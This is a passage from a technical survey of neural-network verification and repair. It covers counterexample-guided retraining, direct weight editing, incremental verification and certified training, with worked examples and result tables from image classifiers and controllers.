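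A positive target margin prevents this. If training must achieve θ − x ≥ 0.1 at every stored counterexample, each new one lies at least 0.1 above the last, so there can be at most ten. A similar argument applies to neural networks. If the margin can't change by more than L per unit of distance, raising it to η at a stored counterexample rules out new counterexamples within η/L of that point, so a bounded region can contain only finitely many. This assumes that training can reach η at every stored point without increasing L. For images with thousands of pixels, the maximum number of counterexamples may also be far too large for the bound to be useful.

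In practice, stopping the verifier at the first violation did little harm. Boetius and colleagues repaired several kinds of network with two versions of the verifier ERAN, one that stopped at the first violation and one that searched for the worst. Their conference slides give the percentages. The remaining cases are failed repairs and ties, which for time include differences of up to 30 seconds.

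| | MNIST (50 repairs) | ACAS Xu (34) | Collision detection (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer rounds with the worst violation | 56% | 79% | 56% |
| Fewer rounds with the first violation | 20% | 18% | 28% |
| Less time with the worst violation | 6% | 0% | 9% |
| Less time with the first violation | 86% | 97% | 10% |

Retraining on the worst violation usually took fewer rounds, but finding it took so long that stopping the search early was faster on nearly all the MNIST and ACAS Xu repairs. The team saw no loop that failed to end, though 7% of the collision-detection repairs failed.

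They also tried searching with PGD first and using the verifier only when PGD found nothing more. On the MNIST network, PGD was about ten times as fast as the early-stopping verifier and sometimes found worse violations, so this approach combined the advantages of both versions. The verifier often still had to find several more counterexamples before it could return a proof, as on four of the Cersyve tasks.

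Another experiment shows that a loop can fail even when a repair exists. The models were linear regressions that predict where a record sits in a database, with a limit on the prediction error. Each model has a single input, so a property only needs to be checked at the two ends of its input range. That takes two constraints, and a standard solver can then find the best repair or prove that none exists. With an error limit of 100, the solver succeeded on 72% of the models. Two counterexample-guided methods, SpecRepair and Ouroboros, succeeded on 58% and 30%. SpecRepair therefore missed a possible repair for at least 14% of the models.

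### Forgetting and memorising

The theory assumes that each update corrects every stored counterexample, but gradient training only lowers the loss, and correcting one input can undo the correction of another. Take a linear model whose margin is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights (0, 1), and two inputs, a = (2, −1) and b = (−1, 2). The margin is 2 at b, which an earlier round corrected, and −1 at a, the new counterexample. A gradient step of size 0.6 on a alone changes the weights to (1.2, 0.4), which raises the margin at a to 2 but lowers it at b to −0.4. The weights (1, 1) would give both inputs a margin of 1, and training on both together can find them. This is why the buffers described in the previous section matter and the stored counterexamples need another check after the last update.

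The opposite failure is to correct every stored counterexample but few new ones. In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repaired text classifiers on sentences that attackers had reworded to change the prediction. Fine-tuning a full layer corrected 100% of the sentences used for repair but did worst of all the methods compared on new attacks. This is more likely with a small repair set, because many different weight changes fit a few examples and most of them don't affect the underlying weakness.

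Retraining can also lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, because it changes the weights that produce the predictions that were already right. A developer can't detect any of these failures from accuracy on the stored counterexamples, which is often the first number a paper reports.

### A case where the headline number misleads

In the Conv-Reluplex experiment of Xu and colleagues, the 99.65% accuracy after retraining was measured on test images that the verifier had generated against the old network. A counterexample depends on one model's decision boundary, and any further training moves that boundary. The retrained network might have classified many of these images correctly even if the extra training had used only ordinary digits. A control network trained that way would have shown whether this was the case, but the paper doesn't include one.

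Xu and colleagues reran the verifier on the new network, using one image each of the digits 1, 3 and 6. The table lists the wrong digits for which the verifier found counterexamples.

| Image | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 | 7, 9 |
| 3 | 5, 8 | None |
| 6 | 5, 8 | None |

This is better evidence than the 99.65%, but it is less favorable, because the specification still fails for one of the three images. Three images are also too few to estimate a rate. The proofs for the 3 and the 6 cover a distance of 0.6 in feature values, not in pixels. If retraining changed the layers that compute the features, the same distance may correspond to a different set of images. For example, if the features had doubled in size, the test would be half as strict.

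### Editing the weights directly

According to *PRUNE* (2025), retraining is not guaranteed to remove the errors and may introduce new ones. Direct repair methods instead treat the required behaviour as constraints and solve for a change to the weights that satisfies them.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) repairs a network on a list of individual inputs by editing a single layer. The repaired model has two sets of weights. The original set determines which units are on, and the edited set determines the values they pass forward. Since an edit can't switch a unit on or off, the output changes linearly with the edited layer's weights, and a linear program can find the smallest change that corrects the output for every listed input. If the solver finds that the program has no solution, no repair of this kind exists for that layer. The running time is polynomial in the size of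 the list.

The two-unit network from the earlier sections shows both outcomes. Its output is the score of class A minus the score of class B, and c = −0.1. The input x = −1 belongs to class A, but the output there is −0.1, so the model misclassifies it as B. Both hidden units are off at this input, so within the last layer only c affects the output. Raising c by 0.15 is the smallest change that gives the input a margin of 0.05. Suppose x = −3, which is outside the region, belongs to class B. The original model classified it correctly, but both units are off there too, so the repair flips the answer to A. If the developer adds a constraint that x = −3 must stay in class B with the same margin, c must be both at least 0.05 and at most −0.05. No value satisfies both, so the solver reports that the last layer can't be repaired.

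WARP addresses this shortage of freedom by editing the layer before the last. With two classes and 768 features, the last layer has 1,536 weights, while a square layer before it has 589,824. The output no longer depends linearly on the edited weights, so Hsu and colleagues approximate it by its slope and solve

minimise (ρ/2)·‖β‖² + λ·Σ ξᵢ

subject to

- mᵢ + aᵢ·β + ξᵢ ≥ γ₁ for every input to repair, with ξᵢ ≥ 0
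- mₚ + aₚ·β ≥ γ₂ for every input to preserve

Here β is the change to the weights, m is an input's current margin, and a holds the rates at which the margin changes with β. The variable ξᵢ keeps the problem solvable by letting an input fall short of its target, with a penalty. The method applies the change, recalculates the rates on the new network, and repeats until every input to be repaired has an actual margin of at least γ₁.

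If the procedure converges, each repaired input also comes with a radius within which its label can't change:

radius = margin / (2L), where L = ‖W‖·‖W_c‖

W and W_c are the weight matrices of the edited layer and the last layer, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. With a margin of 1 and norms of 4 and 2, the radius is 1/16. The radius applies to the features that enter the edited layer, not to the text, so it protects against a reworded sentence only if the rewording moves those features by less than the radius.

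On two text classifiers, WARP corrected all the inputs it was meant to repair and kept its predictions on all the inputs it was meant to preserve. On new attacks, its accuracy was up to 18.8 percentage points higher than that of gradient-based methods. Its side effects are harder to judge. Before the repair, the model undergoes brief ordinary fine-tuning to make the edited layer more responsive. Hsu and colleagues chose their test inputs according to the fine-tuned model's predictions, so that model has 100% accuracy on the ordinary test inputs by construction. The comparison therefore leaves out any accuracy lost during fine-tuning, which a developer would have to measure against the original model.

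### Repairing a whole region

A guarantee for individual points does not cover the rest of each region. Some methods extend it to a whole region by enforcing the constraints at every corner, but the box around an MNIST image has 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) corners.

Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the corners by using a verifier's bounds. Their method, PatchPro, leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small network, or patch, for each region. When an input falls inside a region, the model adds that region's patch to the original output. Training works as follows:

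1. Use DeepPoly to calculate an upper bound on each wrong class's lead over the correct class anywhere in the region.
2. Add up the positive bounds and adjust the patch to reduce the sum.
3. If the sum reaches zero, no wrong class can win, and the region is proved.
4. If it doesn't, cut the parts of the region with the largest remaining bounds in half and continue.

Chi and colleagues report proofs for 100% of the regions they set out to repair, on several image datasets. But the same guarantee is possible without any training, because the method already tests whether an input lies inside a stored region, and a program could return the stored label whenever it does. The value of the patches therefore depends on new images outside every stored region. The proofs don't cover these images, and the method chooses patches for them by a rule of thumb, which may improve robustness or may change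 a correct prediction.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also guarantees its repair for a whole set of inputs, here all those similar to a given input. It bounds the features that the network can produce from that set, then solves for a change to the last layer that keeps the output consistent within those bounds.

| Method | What changes | Guaranteed to be right | Not guaranteed |
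|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Usually all weights | Nothing, until a verifier proves it | Everything else |
| Linear program | One layer | The listed inputs | The rest of their regions, and other inputs |
| WARP | The layer before the last | The repaired and preserved inputs, with a small radius in feature space for the repaired ones | Other wordings and other inputs |
| PatchPro | Added patches | Every input in the stored regions | All inputs outside them |

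Finding the smallest repair for a whole region is hard in general. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers whether changing at most k parameters can make a specification hold. If the new values come from a finite grid, this problem is in the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP, because it involves deciding whether some change works for every input. The paper also notes that practical tools search over continuous weights and then round the result. Rounding can break a constraint that the solver satisfied exactly, so the final check has to use the rounded weights.

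Direct repair suits a short list of faults in a model that is expensive to retrain. If a weakness affects many inputs, retraining is more likely to help with the ones nobody has listed, but it needs more checking afterwards.

### Testing the repaired model

A sound test compares the old and new models on the same samples, with the same verifier, settings and time limits:

1. Fix the weights exactly as the deployed program will use them, including any rounding.
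2. Run the new model on every stored counterexample, to catch forgetting.
3. Measure ordinary accuracy on test data.
4. Choose samples that played no part in the repair, and attack the new model on them from fresh starting points. Include at least one attack that training did not use.
5. Run the verifier on the new model, including on samples that it had already verified on the old one. A proof for the old weights says nothing about the new ones.
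6. Count how many samples moved between verified, falsified and undecided.

Suppose the 1,000 samples in the invented example from the first section all come from held-out data, and certified accuracy rises from 62% to 70% after retraining. The full counts might be:

| Before | Verified after | Falsified after | Undecided after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified (620) | 590 | 8 | 22 |
| Falsified (260) | 60 | 150 | 50 |
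| Undecided (120) | 50 | 12 | 58 |
| **Total after** | 700 | 170 | 130 |

Only 60 of the 110 newly verified samples are certain repairs. The other 50 were undecided before, so the old model may already have been right on them. Another 50 samples no longer have a known counterexample but have no proof either, so it is too early to count them as repaired. Eight samples are certain losses. For the 12 that went from undecided to falsified, the developer can run the old model on the new counterexamples. If the old model also fails on one, the fault existed before retraining.

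True robust accuracy was between 62% and 74% before retraining and is between 70% and 83% now. Because the ranges overlap, the counts don't prove that the model became more robust, although that is by far the most likely explanation. More verification time would help most on the 80 samples that are undecided now and were verified or undecided before.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) made a stricter comparison on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, small enough for exact answers. For each of ten images, they used the verifier Reluplex to find the smallest change that produces each of the nine wrong labels. Reluplex finished for both the original and the adversarially trained network in 35 of the 90 cases. In those 35, the average size of the smallest change rose from 0.039 to 0.165 after adversarial training, a factor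 of 4.2. It fell in seven of them, by 12.8% on average, which means the training made the network weaker in those cases.

The 35 cases may not be typical, because they include only those Reluplex could finish. Across all 90 cases, including those that timed out, the average smallest distance found rose from 0.061 to 0.203, a factor of 3.3. A common worry about adversarial training is that it may only make a model resistant to the attack used in training. The researchers tested this with a different attack, which found distances about 12% above the true minimum on the original network and 11% above it on the retrained one. The attack was about as effective on both networks, so the gain in robustness was real.

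### Reusing earlier verification work

Verifying every sample again after each round of retraining takes a lot of computation. Incremental verification saves some of it by keeping the branch-and-bound tree from the old model. A slightly different model will probably need most of the same splits, so the verifier can start from the old tree's final branches instead of building the tree again. It still has to calculate a new bound for each branch. The branches together cover the whole region, so the new proof is as sound as one from scratch.

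In the two-unit network with c = 0.2, the verifier first calculated a bound for the whole region, which was not enough to prove the property, and then split the region at x = 0. After a small change to the weights, an incremental verifier would start with the two halves and calculate two bounds instead of three. When a proof repeatedly splits regions in two and ends with n of them, it calculates 2n − 1 bounds. Starting from the final regions skips n − 1 of these, just under half.

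In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also choose which old branches to search first. Their tool, Olive, ranks the branches by depth and bound, much as Oliva does in a search from scratch. They compared Olive with an earlier incremental tool, Ivan, on 1,445 problems from 15 altered networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Average speed-ups per network over ordinary branch and bound from scratch ranged from 1.6 to 3.6 times for Ivan and from 1.7 to 36 times for Olive. Olive's average speed-up was below 8 times on 13 of the 15 networks. Its advantage over Ivan came almost entirely from problems with counterexamples, where it can stop early. The two tools took about the same time on problems that end in a proof, where the order makes no difference.

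The savings disappear when the model changes too much. On two CIFAR-10 networks, Olive was still at least twice as fast as a fresh start after the researchers set 3% of the weights to zero. At 7%, it was about 14 times slower on one network and 8 times slower on the other, because the old splits no longer suited the new model. The researchers altered networks only by removing weights or storing them with less precision. Retraining usually changes every weight a little, and the experiments don't show how much retraining a model can undergo before its old tree stops saving time. A developer can find out by running both methods on a few dozen samples first.

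A repair confined to one late layer should be the easiest case, because the bounds on all units before that layer stay the same. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) instead reuses combinations of unit states that the verifier has already ruled out. These combinations depend on the weights, so retraining can invalidate them. They are safer to reuse when checking one unchanged model repeatedly, such as when searching for the largest radius at which a sample can be verified.

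## What should training do with samples that seem robust but cannot be verified?

Retraining and direct repair both start from an input that the model gets wrong, and no such input is known for an undecided sample. Certified training instead changes the model to make its robustness easier to prove, but this lowers accuracy on image classifiers.

### What a failed bound adds to training

Add a weight w to the two-unit network from the earlier sections:

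h(x) = c + w · [ReLU(x + 0.2) − ReLU(x)]

With w = 1, this is the original network. For any positive w, the lowest margin is c, and the margin rises to c + 0.2w for x above 0. The interval bound becomes c − w, so with c = 0.2 and w = 1 the bound is −0.8 and the sample stays undecided.

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst input the attack finds. For two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−h)). The margin is lowest where x is −0.2 or less. Both units output zero there, so w has no effect on the loss. A training step can raise c a little, but it does not change w, which determines how loose the bound is.

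Certified training replaces the margin with the bound, so the loss becomes log(1 + e^(w − c)). A gradient step on this loss raises c and lowers w by the same amount, but only the increase in c makes the model more robust, because lowering w just reduces the verifier's error. With c = 0.2, cutting w from 1 to 0.1 lifts the bound from −0.8 to 0.1, which verifies the sample, while the true lowest margin stays at 0.2. The same cut shrinks the rise in the margin across the region from 0.2 to 0.02. If the model relied on that rise to tell inputs apart, training has removed 90% of it to verify a sample that was already robust.

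How much the model has to give up depends on the verifier. The table assumes c = 0.2.

| Method | Lower bound | Verifies the sample if | Rise in the margin stays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | c − w | w < 0.2 | 0.04 |
| CROWN, slope 1 | c − 0.8w | w < 0.25 | 0.05 |
| α-CROWN, slope 0.5 | c − 0.4w | w < 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Branch and bound, one split | c | always | no limit |

### Training on interval bounds

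For a classifier, the verifier computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each wrong class. Let z be the list of these bounds. If x_adv is the input that an attack finds, then

L(f(x_adv), y) ≤ highest loss in the region ≤ L(−z, y)

where −z serves as a list of scores. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes adversarial training as minimising the left side and certified training as minimising the right side.

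*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) presented one of the first methods, which guaranteed robustness on the training set. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (2018), Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues trained a second network to choose the free parameters of the relaxation, which play the same role as the slopes in α-CROWN. Every choice gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can loosen the bound but can't make it wrong. Each training step updates the second network to tighten the bound, which can't reduce the classifier's accuracy. It also updates the classifier to fit the data and become easier to verify, which can reduce accuracy.

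The simplest version, interval training, computes the bounds with interval arithmetic. According to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, this takes about as much computation as running the network four times. With linear relaxations, the amount of computation grows with the number of input values.

### Why tighter relaxations can train worse

Training with interval arithmetic has usually given better results than training with linear relaxations, even though linear relaxations are tighter, leave less error for training to remove, and so ought to give better models. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two explanations from earlier research. The first is that tighter relaxations can make the loss discontinuous and hard to optimise. The second is that interval training, unlike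 training with other relaxations, makes a network's bounds stay tighter from layer to layer.

A single ReLU can make CROWN's bound discontinuous. Let the margin be c + ReLU(x + b) − 0.75x for x from −1 to 1, with b close to zero. CROWN uses slope 1 for the ReLU's lower line if b is positive and slope 0 if b is negative, so its bound is c − 0.25 + b for positive b and c − 0.75 for negative b. If a training step moves b from 0.01 to −0.01, the bound falls by 0.51, although the gradient at b = 0.01 implies a fall of only 0.02. The interval bound is c − 0.75 for either sign of b, so it doesn't jump, but it is never tighter than CROWN's here.

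The looseness still reduces standard accuracy. Melis and colleagues list an interval-trained CIFAR-10 network with a standard accuracy of 67.49% at 2/255, while their adversarially trained network reached 88.67%. De Palma mentions recent attempts to train with tighter relaxations by smoothing the loss.

### COLT: training on spurious counterexamples

COLT, which Balunovic and Vechev (2020) introduced in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, runs attacks inside the relaxation itself. It trains the network in stages:

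1. Train the whole network on attacks in the input region.
2. Freeze the first layer and enclose everything it can output for a given region in a zonotope, a many-sided shape that keeps some of the dependence between values.
3. Use PGD to search the zonotope for the point on which the remaining layers do worst, and train those layers on it.
4. Freeze the next layer and repeat.

Many points in the zonotope don't correspond to any input, so COLT knowingly trains on spurious counterexamples. The two-unit network shows why this helps. Its spurious counterexample at x = −0.2, which the ReLU triangles allow, now has a margin of 0.2 − 0.4w. Training the last layer on this point lowers w, which ordinary adversarial training did not do. The margin there turns positive once w is below 0.5, which is also where α-CROWN starts to verify the sample. (Zonotopes are looser than triangles, so COLT itself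 would push w lower.)

*Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) points out a weakness in this approach. When a relaxation is loose, strong counterexamples are easy to find inside it and lie far from its boundary, so correcting them doesn't guarantee a tighter relaxation. COLT adds a penalty on unstable units, which targets the looseness directly.

COLT reached 78.4% standard accuracy and 60.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. Its drawback is complexity, because each stage can need its own radius, learning rate and penalty weight.

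### IBP-R: larger attacks and a penalty on looseness

A simpler method, IBP-R, trains all layers at once. After a warm-up phase, its loss is

max over the enlarged region of L + (ρ/2) · Σ max(0, −l) · max(0, u) + λ‖θ‖₁

The attack searches a region 2.1 times as wide as the one to be verified at 2/255, and 1.7 times as wide at 8/255, which gives the model a larger margin inside the smaller region. The sum runs over all units, where l and u are the bounds on a unit's input, computed by interval arithmetic. Each unstable unit adds −lu/2, the area of the triangle that encloses its ReLU, and stable units add zero. In the two-unit network the areas are 0.48 and 0.5, and training can reduce them by narrowing each unit's input range or moving it to one side of zero. The last term keeps the parameters small.

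The table compares IBP-R with a reimplementation of COLT, using the same verifier for both. It gives means over three runs.

| ε | Method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | COLT | 78.37% | 65.66% | 61.88% | 8.5 h |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.19% | 66.39% | 61.97% | 2.6 h |
| 2/255 | IBP-R with masking | 78.22% | 66.28% | 61.69% | 2.7 h |
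| 8/255 | COLT | 51.94% | 31.68% | 28.73% | 2.9 h |
| 8/255 | IBP-R | 51.43% | 31.89% | 27.87% | 1.6 h |
| 8/255 | IBP-R with masking | 52.74% | 32.78% | 27.55% | 1.6 h |

Masking drops the penalty for any sample on which the training attack has just found a counterexample. A tight relaxation doesn't help when the specification is false, so the penalty would only distort the model. Of the methods in this section, masking comes closest to treating falsified and undecided samples differently during training.

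The benefit of masking was small. At 2/255, all the differences were within the spread between runs. At 8/255, with masking, standard accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points and accuracy under attack by 0.9, but certified accuracy fell by 0.3. The two versions also used different radii and penalty weights at 8/255, so masking may not explain the whole difference. The sorting is also imprecise because the attack searches the enlarged region, so a sample can lose its penalty over a counterexample at 1.5ε even if the model is right everywhere within ε.

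### Mixing attacks and bounds

Most recent methods combine the loss from an attack with the loss from interval bounds. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

- MTL-IBP adds the losses: (1 − α) · L(f(x_adv), y) + α · L(−z, y).
- CC-IBP first mixes the leads at x_adv with the lower bounds z, in the same proportions, and then calculates one loss.
- SABR applies interval arithmetic to a small box that contains x_adv and lies inside the region. A larger α means a larger box.

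In the two-unit network, the attack finds a margin of c and the interval bound is c − w, so CC-IBP trains on

(1 − α)c + α(c − w) = c − αw

With c = 0.2, w = 1 and α = 0.1, the mixed value is 0.1, which is positive even though the interval bound is −0.8. The pressure to lower w is less than a tenth of that in pure interval training, so the model keeps more of its response. The mixed value is no longer a valid bound, so a low training loss does not prove that the model is robust. This does no harm, because a separate verifier checks the finished model, usually with branch and bound.

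Melis and colleagues lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 in their own mixed loss on TinyImageNet. Standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as α fell. Certified accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply. Too much weight on the bounds can therefore reduce even certified accuracy, presumably because the verifier can't certify an image that the model gets wrong.

### Training on unverified regions

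In control problems, the specification covers a whole range of states, and a bound for the entire range is far too loose to train on. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, address this by splitting the range during training. Their method, CT-BaB, trains a controller together with a function V that must fall at every step. They object that training on counterexamples removes violations but does nothing to tighten the bounds that the verifier later computes. CT-BaB works as follows:

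1. Divide the range of states into boxes.
2. For each box, calculate an upper bound on the violation from a linear relaxation, and use PGD to look for the worst real violation.
3. Train on the average over all boxes of max(0, bound + ε) + λ · max(0, PGD violation + ε), plus a term that keeps the stable region from shrinking. Here ε is a small safety margin.
4. After each pass over the boxes, cut every box with a positive bound in two, along the dimension that gives the lowest loss.
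5. When training ends, pass the boxes to α,β-CROWN, which splits the unproved ones further.

Splitting the region reduces how much the model has to change to be verified. In the two-unit network with c = 0.2, interval bounds can verify the right half of the region as a single piece only if w is below 0.25. If that half is split into two pieces, any w below 0.67 is enough, and with four pieces the original w = 1 can be verified.

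The table compares CT-BaB with the counterexample training of Yang, Dai and colleagues. The stable region is the set of states from which the controller provably reaches its target, measured by volume.

| System | Verification, counterexample training | Verification, CT-BaB | Stable region, counterexample training | Stable region, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 33 s | 1.8 s | 239 | 505 |
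| Drone, full state known | 1.1 h | 49 s | 3.29 | 54.39 |
| Drone with sensor | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

On these systems, easier proofs came with larger stable regions, not a loss of performance. Splitting is a plausible reason, but the two methods also use different terms to enlarge the region, so the bounds may not explain all of the increase.

Much of the time saved on the drone with a sensor comes from reusing the training boxes. When α,β-CROWN started from the whole range instead of these boxes, it had not finished after 12 hours. Training ended with 20.4 million boxes, 6% of them unproved, and the final verification still visited 2.7 billion branches. Training with CT-BaB often took longer than with the older method, but on this system its total time was the lowest. The largest systems have only eight numbers per state, which Shi and colleagues name as a limitation.

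In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023) use unverified boxes differently to train a barrier function, which is another kind of safety certificate. Every 20 passes over the data, their verifier splits the unproved boxes down to a minimum size, then adds the centre of each remaining box to the training data as a "counterexample". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a failed proof doesn't make the barrier function invalid, so some of these centres may satisfy every condition.

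Such a centre can't be used to see what is wrong with the bound. In the two-unit network, the centre of the right half is x = 0.5, where the real margin is 0.4, but the interval bound for the box is −0.6. CT-BaB would train on the −0.6. Still, the method worked on a pendulum with a network of 36 hidden units. A version trained on fixed data violated the conditions in places, but it passed verification after training on the extra points. The whole process took 1,214 seconds. A version that got its counterexamples from an exact solver had no proof after 5,312 seconds.

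Treating undecided boxes as falsified probably did little harm there. The loss comes from the conditions themselves, so the centre of a box can't have a wrong label, and the very small boxes concentrate training where real violations are likely. For images, a spurious candidate far from any real violation would be much less useful for training.

### Current results on CIFAR-10

Two methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. The certified network, the student, learns from it through distillation, which means imitating another model's outputs or internal values. De Palma's CC-Dist adds a term to CC-IBP that pulls the student's last hidden layer towards the teacher's. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack's part of the loss:

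(1 − α) · KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α · L(−z, y)

The student learns to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original, and KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If the teacher puts cat at 80% and dog at 10%, the student's ideal logit lead of cat over dog is log 8, or about 2.1. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling however large the lead grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that the teacher's finite target makes training smoother.

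The table shows results for CIFAR-10. The last column is AutoAttack accuracy minus certified accuracy, in percentage points.

| ε | Training | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial (De Palma's teacher) | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% | 72.1 |
| 2/255 | Intervals | 67.49% | not given | 55.99% | |
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% | 5.5 |
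| 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.2 |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.3 |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (De Palma's teacher) | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% | 41.6 |
| 8/255 | Intervals | 48.51% | not given | 35.28% | |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% | 1.2 |
| 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 1.4 |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.9 |

(The teachers' certified accuracies cover only the first 500 test images, because their proofs take so long.)

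The teachers withstand more attacks than any of the students, yet the verifier can prove almost nothing about them. Certified training therefore closes the gap between empirical and verified robustness by making proofs possible, but the loss of accuracy is large. De Palma compares one CC-Dist student at each radius with its teacher. At 2/255, the student has 6.7 percentage points less standard accuracy and 2.6 points less AutoAttack accuracy. At 8/255, the differences are 23 and 4.8 points.

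The ranking of the two distillation methods is less clear. When Melis and colleagues trained both in the same software with the same teacher, certified accuracy at 2/255 was 65.20% for AD-CERT and 59.80% for CC-Dist. But they used the settings chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist did almost five points better in De Palma's experiments. Kaulen's CNN-7 network from the 2026 verification competition beats both methods at 2/255 on standard accuracy and, at 66.04%, on certified accuracy.

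At 8/255, SortNet has the best result in Melis and colleagues' comparison, with 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% standard accuracy. Its architecture, which doesn't use ReLUs, limits how fast the output can change with the input, so robustness is easier to prove. At 2/255, however, its certified accuracy is only 56.94%.

### A contrary result: Veriphi

*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) reports that adversarial training is much better for verification on CIFAR-10. The table shows the paper's "verified accuracy", with the radii converted to the usual scale.

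| Training | 0.26/255 | 0.51/255 | 1.02/255 | 1.53/255 | 2.04/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82% | 55% | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| Intervals, trained at 2/255 | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial, trained at 8/255 | 94% | 90% | 80% | 67% | 58% |

The headline 94% is for a radius of about a quarter of one brightness step, where even the ordinary network reaches 82%. Only the last column is comparable with the 2/255 results above. The training radii also differ by a factor of four, which favours the adversarially trained network.

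It is also unclear what the percentages measure. Certified accuracy can't exceed standard accuracy, which the Veriphi paper doesn't report. Its model is a small fully connected network with about 191,000 parameters. A standard accuracy of 94% or more is very unlikely for such a model, since De Palma's seven-layer convolutional network, adversarially trained at 8/255, classifies only 78% of images correctly. The percentages may count only correctly classified images. In that case, if the model classified 40% of images correctly, a figure of 58% would correspond to a certified accuracy of 23%.

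The interval training probably didn't work as intended, since it did slightly worse than ordinary training at the smaller radii. Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values make interval bounds useless, but other interval-trained networks have been certified on 56% of the same dataset at a radius of 2/255.

Their MNIST results contain a more basic problem. The interval-trained network's verified accuracy is 18% at a radius of 0.01 and 78% at 0.08. A proof for the larger region also covers the smaller one, so verified accuracy on the same model can't rise with the radius. Each figure comes from a random sample of 512 images, which explains differences of a few points but not 60.

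Veriphi's claim could still be partly true. A small network trained at 8/255 may be fairly easy to verify at 2/255, and IBP-R relies on the same effect when it attacks enlarged regions. Some adversarially trained networks can also be verified on some samples. De Palma's teacher for TinyImageNet has a certified accuracy of 17.4% at a radius of 1/255, compared with 32.6% for its student. But Veriphi doesn't show that adversarial training gives better certified accuracy when the networks, radii and definitions are the same.

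### More computation or a more provable model

Better verification works well when a model is already close to verifiable. On one IBP-R network at 2/255, 11.66% of the properties timed out with an older rule for choosing splits and 5.70% with a new one. The new rule halved the timeouts without reducing accuracy, because the network was the same.

Giving the verifier more time on these samples works badly for ordinary adversarially trained networks. Melis and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds per image, and the verifier proved none of the first ten images for any of their teacher networks. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, roughly 7,200 CIFAR-10 test images seem robust on the teacher but are unverified. With De Palma's limit of 600 seconds per image, checking them could take 50 days on one machine, and nearly all would probably remain undecided. The student has only about 630 such images,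 which would take at most about four and a half days. Balunovic and Vechev also warn that certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set with COLT can take several days.

Using more computation for verification does not change the model's predictions. However, the developer has to repeat that computation after every retraining, while a more verifiable model needs less of it for all later checks. The accuracy lost through certified training affects every user, including those who never needed a proof.

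Treating an undecided sample as a weakness means accepting that drawback to correct something that may not be wrong. The opposite mistake is to treat a falsified sample as hard to prove. In the faulty two-unit network, where c = −0.1, lowering w can't produce a proof because the bound is −0.1 even at w = 0, so only raising c corrects the fault. Certified training raises c but also lowers w for no benefit, whereas an ordinary training step on the counterexample would have corrected c without changing w.

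The small effect of masking in IBP-R suggests that, during certified training, the choice of samples for the penalty matters less than the overall weight on the bounds. The larger decision is whether to use certified training at all. If the goal is fewer errors under attack, the CIFAR-10 results favour adversarial training with no special treatment of the undecided samples, but the resulting networks can offer hardly any guarantees for particular inputs.

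A small trial can help the developer decide, using 50 undecided samples picked at random and ten times the verifier's usual limit. If the verifier proves most of them robust, more computation is the better choice. If it finds counterexamples, those belong in the retraining data. If nearly all stay undecided, the model has to change, and it makes sense to start with a small α and raise it only while the gain in certified accuracy outweighs the loss in standard accuracy.

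A system can also act on failed proofs after deployment. The 2017 method includes a detector that flags an input when the verifier can't prove that the prediction is the same throughout the region around it. If an attacker flips the prediction by changing an image by at most ε, the region around the changed image contains the original, which has a different prediction, so no sound proof is possible. The detector therefore catches every such attack, but it also flags harmless inputs whose proofs fail for other reasons. With De Palma's adversarially trained teachers for CIFAR-10, it would flag nearly every image.

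## Do these methods work for language models?

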